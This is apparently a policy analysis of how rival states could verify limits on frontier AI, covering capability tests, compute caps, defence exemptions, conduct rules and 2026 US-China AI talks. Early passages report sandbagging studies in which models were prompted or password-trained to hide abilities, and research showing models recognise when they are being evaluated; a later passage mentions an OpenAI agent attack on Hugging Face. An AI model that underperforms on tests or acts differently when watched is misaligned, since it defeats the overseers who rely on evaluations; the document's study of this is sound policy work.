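A test can show that a model has an ability, but failing the test doesn't show that the model lacks it. This matters more between states than in the market. A company that sells a model will work hard to get a high score, while a state under a capability limit wants a low score and, because it controls the model, could make it underperform.

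Faking a low score appears feasible. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues prompted leading models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while doing well on ordinary tests. They also trained models to hide particular abilities from anyone who didn't supply a password, which B's inspectors wouldn't have.

A government can report a misleading result without being dishonest. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues had models sort records of tests from records of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this ability as increasingly common. If a model behaves more cautiously when its input resembles a test, A could honestly report a score that is too low.

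Honest testers can also get very different results from the same model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% when run with the foundation's standard software. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. A treaty banning models that score above 80% would have allowed GPT-6 Astra under the first result and banned it under the second. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models fairly, but B would want the higher one because A could write its own software.

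Tests also become too easy. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said they were not robust. A limit set in hours would need a rule for choosing among such figures, and A and B would probably prefer different ones.

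### How a company uses a capability threshold

AI companies already apply capability criteria to their own models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has High and Critical levels for several kinds of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person's help. The level doesn't depend on the customer's purpose. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development.

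GPT-6 Astra shows how this works. In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out the Critical level, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls, confirmed the Critical level on 1 September, and began releasing the restricted public version two days later. The threshold changed how OpenAI guards the model and who can use its full abilities, but it didn't stop OpenAI from building it.

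This would do little to reassure a rival, since OpenAI writes the definition, runs the tests and decides what follows. But the company's approach in August, which was to treat a model as above the line unless testers could show it was below, would be useful in a treaty. A would gain less from faking a low score, because it would have to offer convincing evidence of the model's limits, and failing B's test wouldn't be enough. The drawback is that many harmless models would also be treated as above the line.

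The definition would be harder to borrow. A and B would have to agree on how many systems count as "many", and on which ones are well protected, without revealing too much about their own defences. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives other possible examples, such as a ban on systems that can copy themselves without help or do a large share of today's intellectual work. Finke thinks rules like these could in principle capture the danger without a proxy. But no one has yet defined a level of ability so that the definition would still work if a party tried to get round it.

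### What a cap costs

A cap interferes less with tolerated defence work if it exempts models that already exist. The sample capability clause covers them, so A would lose its network defenders at once. The draft agreement forbids only new training, so A could keep using its current model to patch networks and read satellite images, and could adapt it with up to 10²³ operations.

The disadvantage would come later, if attackers found a new technique that the old model couldn't handle. A might then need a larger training run to produce a better defender. The draft agreement allows exceptions and gives safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples, but not military defence. The United States and China could each veto an exception, so each would need its rival's consent to improve its defences in this way.

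The cap would miss many weapons. Under the draft agreement, a drone-guidance model that took 10²¹ operations to train would need neither approval nor a report, even if its owner built thousands of drones to carry it.

A cap also sets the leading state back more than its follower. Finke estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. A cap would rule out training runs that the leader could do now but the follower couldn't do yet. As algorithms improve, the follower can catch up without exceeding the limit. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their own proposal, but they accept it because they think a race to superintelligence is worse.

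The follower would also object, because the leader would keep its existing models while the follower couldn't use a very large training run to match them. Officials in Beijing might see a cap as a way to make a temporary American lead last. They would have more reason to think so if the best models stayed inside American companies than if many of the strongest were public.

### What a limit is for and when it should end

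Finke considers an agreement in which the NATO countries and China cap training compute, and asks when they should relax the cap. He stresses that the cap wouldn't pause AI, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it. If algorithms improved threefold a year, then after five years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would match one of 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations at the start.

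The parties would therefore need to know what the cap was meant to achieve. Finke mentions several possible aims, including preventing AI systems from escaping control, preventing engineered pandemics, keeping military AI from undermining deterrence, and avoiding mass unemployment. Two states could sign the same text for different reasons. If A mainly feared losing control of its own systems, it might want to lift the cap once researchers had made them safer. If B mainly feared that A would gain a strategic monopoly, safer systems wouldn't remove that fear, and B might want to keep the cap until it had caught up.

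Earlier treaties offer little help. Finke reviews agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the ozone layer and the climate. None sets out specific conditions for ending the agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave early.

He judges possible conditions for ending the cap by how accurately they track the danger, how much freedom they leave to governments, how easily the parties can verify them and whether they have worked before, in that order of importance. A fixed end date is simple to verify, but it could arrive before the danger has passed, and developers could spend the last months preparing for a burst of training. The parties could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident. Progress in safety research would track the danger more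 accurately, though experts don't agree on how much progress is enough.

He recommends postponing the question. The agreement would last five years and set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe disruption of society and AI systems that escape control. If the parties couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

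Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken about that long. If a state outside the agreement suddenly began to catch up, the members would have time to respond. He would leave out the right to withdraw if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing advanced AI.

The notice period looks less generous to B, which has to consider A's conversion time, meaning how long A would need to switch permitted chips to a forbidden run. With 100,000 H100s at half speed, A could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over three weeks. The Iran agreement, by comparison, aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough uranium for one bomb. Scher and colleagues recognise that conversion time stays short if an agreement leaves the chips in place. If governments got rid of the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need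 a decade or more to rebuild, but both sides would have to give up most of the AI they now use, including the systems that defend their networks.

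## Rules that combine the two criteria or restrict conduct instead

A capability cap strict enough to give State B a long warning would deprive State A of the models that defend its networks, while a purpose rule that allows those models gives State B very little to check. Several researchers have therefore looked for intermediate rules. One approach caps capability but makes an exception for defence, another caps only military models, and a third keeps military and civilian AI apart. Conduct rules restrict particular acts rather than possession. The most disputed of them is a ban on intelligence recursion.

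### A ceiling with an inspected exemption for defence

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues combines a limit on training compute with exceptions that both powers must approve, and negotiators could add an exception for military defence. One power would declare a network-defence site, the model it runs there and the number of chips. In return for accepting inspections, it could run a model trained with more compute than the limit allows.

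The Chemical Weapons Convention has an exemption limited by both purpose and quantity. A state may make up to 10 kg a year of the most dangerous chemicals at one site outside its single small plant, for protective work such as testing gas masks. It must declare that site and open it to inspectors. The limit allows plenty for testing masks but far too little for a war.

For AI, the equivalent of a quantity limit would be a limit on chips. Suppose A's defenders want to search 1,000 programs a month and use a billion tokens on each. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly two operations per weight for each token, so the month's work would take about 2 × 10²³ operations. About 150 H100s could do that at half speed. If the ceiling on training is 10²⁶ operations, the exemption is fairly safe, because those chips would need more than 40 years to perform a forbidden run. If the ceiling is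 10²⁴, they would need only about five months.

But A can always justify more than 150 chips, and could honestly ask for 15,000. A laboratory needs only a limited amount of nerve agent to test its masks, while network defenders can use almost any amount of computing. The AI Security Institute found that each doubling of inference compute added about the same progress in simulated attacks, and the search for flaws may well follow the same pattern.

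Exemptions can undo much of a ban. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, banned the pesticide methyl bromide in rich countries from 2005 but allowed "critical uses". For that year the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its 1991 consumption, although the limit the year before the ban had been 30%. The exemptions continued for more than a decade. The veto in the draft agreement would prevent exemptions from growing like this, but only by letting B decide how well A may defend itself.

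To limit what they learn, inspectors could count chips and check cables, using the pods that Scher and Thiergart suggest, without reading any prompts. They would still learn the location and rough size of A's network defence. They could not tell whether the agents were repairing A's systems or attacking someone else's unless they also traced the connections. B would therefore be accepting that A keeps a model able to attack, and B is more likely to accept this if it has an exempt model of its own.

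### Compute limits for military models alone

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, suggest applying compute limits only to military AI. Both work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, but the paper gives their own views. They favour limiting compute because governments can measure it. They recognise that a limit on all advanced models is contentious because it could harm innovation, privacy and economic competitiveness. They think a limit on military systems might avoid much of that.

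The proposal rests on the hypothesis that growth in compute is more closely linked to particular dangers in military AI than in AI generally. It calls for research to test this in autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. If the link held, a monitoring system modelled on nuclear verification could track compute in the military projects of every participating country.

Some of the evidence in their own paper counts against the hypothesis. They describe how Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2-Chat, play the leaders of rival countries in a simulation. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues (2025) got similar results from 12 newer models, and better reasoning didn't remove the problem. Simulations like these provide little evidence of how an army would use a model. But if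 older and newer models share the fault, a compute limit set between them would not exclude it. The limit would also miss the drone-guidance model, which is dangerous at a tiny scale.

A more basic difficulty is deciding whose training to count. Fujimoto and Benz define military AI systems as those that a country's military institutions develop, operate or use. Suppose A's army takes a commercial model that needed 10²⁶ operations to train and fine-tunes it with another 10²⁰. If the limit covers all the training behind any model the army uses, the army may lose the AI that defends its networks, even though a supermarket could lawfully run the same model. If the limit covers only the army's own training, the total is only 10²⁰, which is below almost any limit.

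Under either reading, the commercial model stays in the country. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. An ordinary data-centre link of 10 gigabits a second can copy that in under three minutes, so B would have almost no warning if A's army decided to use the model.

Checking such a limit would also be more intrusive, because all the inspections would take place at military sites, whereas most of the chips under a general limit are in commercial data centres. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that getting the leading powers to open up their military AI looks like an insurmountable hurdle for now, but they think this makes the research more urgent. The research might be useful first for systems that armies train from scratch, if any of those turn out to need a lot of compute.

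### Keeping military and civilian AI apart

Two rivals could agree on a boundary between military and civilian AI and inspect only the civilian side, without limiting military AI. India made a similar arrangement for nuclear energy. Under a 2006 plan, it agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under international safeguards and kept the rest, along with its weapons facilities, closed to inspectors. Other countries then agreed to sell it nuclear fuel.

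Critics of the deal pointed out that imported uranium for the civilian reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs. The same would happen with chips. If A makes 100,000 chips a year and its businesses need 60,000, importing 60,000 for the businesses lets A's armed forces have everything A makes, even if no imported chip crosses the boundary. Model weights pose a worse problem, because A can send a copy across the boundary and keep the original.

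Vaynman and Volpe, whose earlier work placed AI in the dead zone for arms control, now propose trying to move it out. Their chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. As the editors summarise it, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would agree on standards that make military systems visibly different from civilian ones. The standards might require special hardware, particular safety protocols or a watermark, a hidden pattern in a model's output that a detector can find. Companies would join because governments might pay more for compliant products and help with the cost, and because outsiders could lose access to valuable markets.

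Adding a detectable difference between permitted and banned systems, such as a watermark, can make verification much easier. Fujimoto and Benz describe how INF inspectors told the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25 by measuring the neutrons each gave off. Those neutrons came from the warheads and nobody could switch them off, whereas a watermark exists only if the developer adds it.

That lets A cheat by using an unmarked civilian model for military work. Armies mark their hospitals with a red cross because it protects them, but marking a data centre as military would make it a target, so A would be tempted to leave the mark off. Watermarks are also weak because the outputs of military AI mostly stay on secret networks, where B can't run its detector.

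The cartel also has an unusual enforcement problem. Members of an ordinary cartel agree to keep prices high, and a member cheats by secretly selling at a discount. Here, cheating would mean selling unmarked models, and the most interested customer would be a defence ministry, whose own government is supposed to enforce the standard. The Pentagon's insistence on "all lawful uses" suggests that a government may not enforce the standard strictly against itself.

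Marking civilian systems might work better than marking military ones. If states spared consumer data centres from attack, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, the owners would have a reason to seek the mark and let inspectors in. The inspectors would see commercial secrets, but the inspected state would mind that less than revealing military ones.

Even a perfect boundary between civilian and military AI would put A's AI research, the work that B has most reason to fear, on the civilian side. A company that builds AI systems to design their successors may have no contract with any army, so it would qualify as civilian.

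### Rules on behaviour

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe advise managing a state's behaviour when rivals can't check what it possesses. Space law has moved in this direction since the talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. The following April the United States promised not to carry out destructive anti-satellite missile tests. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on other states to do the same, with Russia and China voting against.

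The promise doesn't require anyone to define an anti-satellite weapon, which negotiators in the 1970s and 1980s failed to do. Anyone with a good radar can detect a breach, but only after the debris is in orbit. The United States also gave up little by making the promise, because it had shown in 2008 that it could shoot down a satellite.

Cyber operations offer a closer precedent. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The agreement did not cover spying for national security, so it restricted an act only when it served a certain purpose. FireEye, an American security company, reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen steeply, though the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement. By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at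 the National Security Agency, was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the agreement's terms. To prove a breach, investigators needed to know what the thieves had done with the data, which is much harder than showing that they took it.

A simpler rule would forbid AI agents to break into another state's networks for any reason. Violations would be easier to judge, but the rule would probably be impossible to agree on because both governments spy this way. A rule against causing damage is more realistic, but an intruder who has done no damage yet looks the same as a spy. In 2020, Russian hackers entered American government networks through a tampered update to SolarWinds software. The update went out from March, and a security firm discovered the intrusion in December. The United States formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service the following April. During the roughly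 nine months before the discovery, the hackers might have been able to do more than read files.

Conduct rules suit acts that the victim can survive. If one state's agents disrupt another's customs service, the victim can repair it, work out who was responsible and respond. If they disable its nuclear command system in the first minutes of a war, the victim may not be able to respond at all, and the prospect of punishment does nothing to deter the attacker.

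Some conduct rules concern how a state makes decisions, which outsiders can observe even less. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might sensibly insist that its adversary keep people in control of weapons, since a hostile officer may be less dangerous than a machine that optimises for military objectives. They cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported five American missiles. He judged the alarm false and did not report it as an attack. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

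Petrov was useful because he had reason to doubt the system and could go against it. A rule that only requires a person to be involved doesn't guarantee either. An officer who approves 1,000 strikes in a 12-hour shift has 43 seconds for each. B would see the strikes but couldn't tell whether the officer had thought about them or only pressed a button.

### Intelligence recursion as a red line

Taken literally, a ban on intelligence recursion restricts conduct, because A breaches it when people stop directing the research. A must first have a capability, a model good enough to work without them. B objects because it expects a recursion to lead to a strategic monopoly, which sounds more like a purpose, but B would be no safer if A started one to find better medicines.

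As a conduct rule, a ban has the advantage of sparing most of what A does. Its network agents and image readers could continue, and so could AI research with scientists in charge. The difficulty is that automation comes in degrees. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a model that does AI research 100 times faster than a person, with 10,000 copies running at once, and they argue that even a tenfold gain overall would fit a decade of progress into a year. A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much of the work AI would have to take over. If AI does a share *a* of the work, *s* times faster than people, the whole project speeds up by

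1 ÷ [(1 − a) + a/s]

With *s* at 100, automating half the work only doubles the speed. The tenfold gain requires AI to do about 91% of the work, and at 99% the gain is about fiftyfold. So nearly everything that alarms Hendrycks and colleagues could happen while people still did a tenth of the research, and the project would not count as fully autonomous. The formula ignores the chips that experiments need, which would probably keep the real gains well below these figures. But a very small staff would still be enough to satisfy a rule that only bans research without people.

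In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object that MAIM has no obvious threshold at which a state should attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines need not be precise. They have a point. NATO's founding treaty promises a response to an "armed attack" without listing what counts, and few people think this has made the promise worthless. A vague line can even deter better than a sharp one, because a rival doesn't know how far it can safely go.

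The reply is weaker for an activity that every leading developer is already drifting towards. A state can avoid an armed attack on a NATO member without giving up anything it does every day, but A's companies automate a little more of their research each month because doing so is profitable. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that panellists at a forum in Hong Kong agreed that the industry is already dealing with AI systems that help to build their successors. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If the companies don't know, a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to know either.

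The vagueness also affects the attacker. B must be confident enough of a breach to risk a war, and A must believe that B is that confident. B might notice that A's leading laboratory had stopped hiring researchers, or had taken chips away from paying customers to run experiments, but a company with an ordinary new product might do both. The best evidence would come from logs or from someone inside the laboratory, which would have the fewest people just when the breach became complete.

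The RAND and Perry World House collection contains differing views on whether B should be so afraid. James Fearon doubts that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of work, would let a state disarm a nuclear rival. The rival could use decoys, move its forces at random and keep its networks offline, and the attacker could never test the whole plan before trying it. If he is right, a recursion threatens B's economy and conventional forces far more than its survival, and an attack on A's data centres would be hard to justify. Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail might still strike. Sarah Kreps sees the greatest danger in a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, and thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. On her view, a vague red line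 might prolong the uncertainty that leads to mistakes.

A limit on pace might be more practical than a ban. Free Press Journal reports that Dario Amodei's latest essay sets out five principles for AI legislation and includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A speed limit suits gradual automation, and a government could write it as a cap on the computing that AI agents may use for their own experiments. Inspectors would then need access to the laboratory's logs, which would show them its research methods.

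### A's three jobs under each design

Where a design needs a training ceiling, the table uses 10²⁶ operations. It presents A's network agents, image readers and AI research from B's point of view.

| Design | Can B see a breach? | What does checking reveal? | Does A keep its defence work? | How much warning does B get? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling with inspected exemption | Probably, for a large forbidden training run. Hardly, if exempt network agents turn to attack | Where A's network defence is and how big it is | Network agents continue within a quota. Image readers need an exemption of their own or a smaller model. Research continues below the ceiling | A few weeks for a forbidden run if A has 100,000 H100s. Minutes if the agents switch jobs |
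| Compute limit on military models | Not if A's army quietly copies a civilian model | Military sites and their computing | Under a strict count, A loses any network agent or image reader built on a large commercial model. Civilian research is untouched | Minutes |
| Separation with marks | Seldom, because A can leave the mark off | Mostly commercial secrets, if inspectors stay on the civilian side | Network agents and image readers continue. So does research, whatever its speed | Minutes |
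| Conduct rule against damaging attacks | Usually, though B may take months to identify the attacker | Very little, since B examines its own networks | All three jobs continue | None before the first attack |
| Ban on intelligence recursion | Mainly through insiders or logs | The laboratory's staff, methods and results | Network agents and image readers continue. Research continues under A's scientists | Depends on how early an insider talks |

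Under every rule in the table, B gets at most a few minutes' warning that A's network agents have turned to attack. B gets much better warning of large training runs, almost entirely because of the ceiling. Two rivals could adopt several rules at once, such as a ceiling on new training and a conduct rule against damaging attacks, and the weaknesses would only partly overlap. B would still have to protect its own networks well enough to survive a first breach.

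### What the American and Chinese governments have said

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under their trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Taiwan's UDN reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent led it and agreed to set up a special channel for major AI incidents. Both men handle economic policy, not defence. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised another meeting by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

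*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Shared testing methods would be a useful step towards a capability criterion, but he named no capability limit for either country. Public statements don't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

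The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. UDN says the two governments had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for the 27th. In December, however, Free Press Journal described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear and said Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

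After the summit, Bessent described an understanding on human involvement in major military operations, according to Reuters. It is the closest either government has come to a criterion, though it is a conduct rule. It is wider than the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and President Xi that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese version is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation at once.

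Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. None of A's three jobs launches a military operation, so all three would comply with the understanding, including research that came close to a recursion. Neither government has published a list of permitted purposes or a limit on capability for the other to accept or reject.

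Individual Chinese experts have gone further than their government. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told the Hong Kong forum that restrictions should target systems able to go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. His criterion is capability, though he offered it as an argument against slowing AI as a whole. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, urged the two sides to start with the incident channel by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

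Gong's modest suggestion addresses a real danger. In a discussion that Fujimoto and Benz cite, Meserole argued that if a country's military AI caused an accident that looked like aggression, it would be extremely hard to calm the situation. Governments usually settle such misunderstandings by presenting evidence until they agree on an explanation, but an AI system's behaviour may be hard to explain. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI took days to trace to its own agents, would be a good test for a shared definition. The United States and China would have to decide whether an incident like that calls for an alert, and whether to send one while the cause is still unknown.
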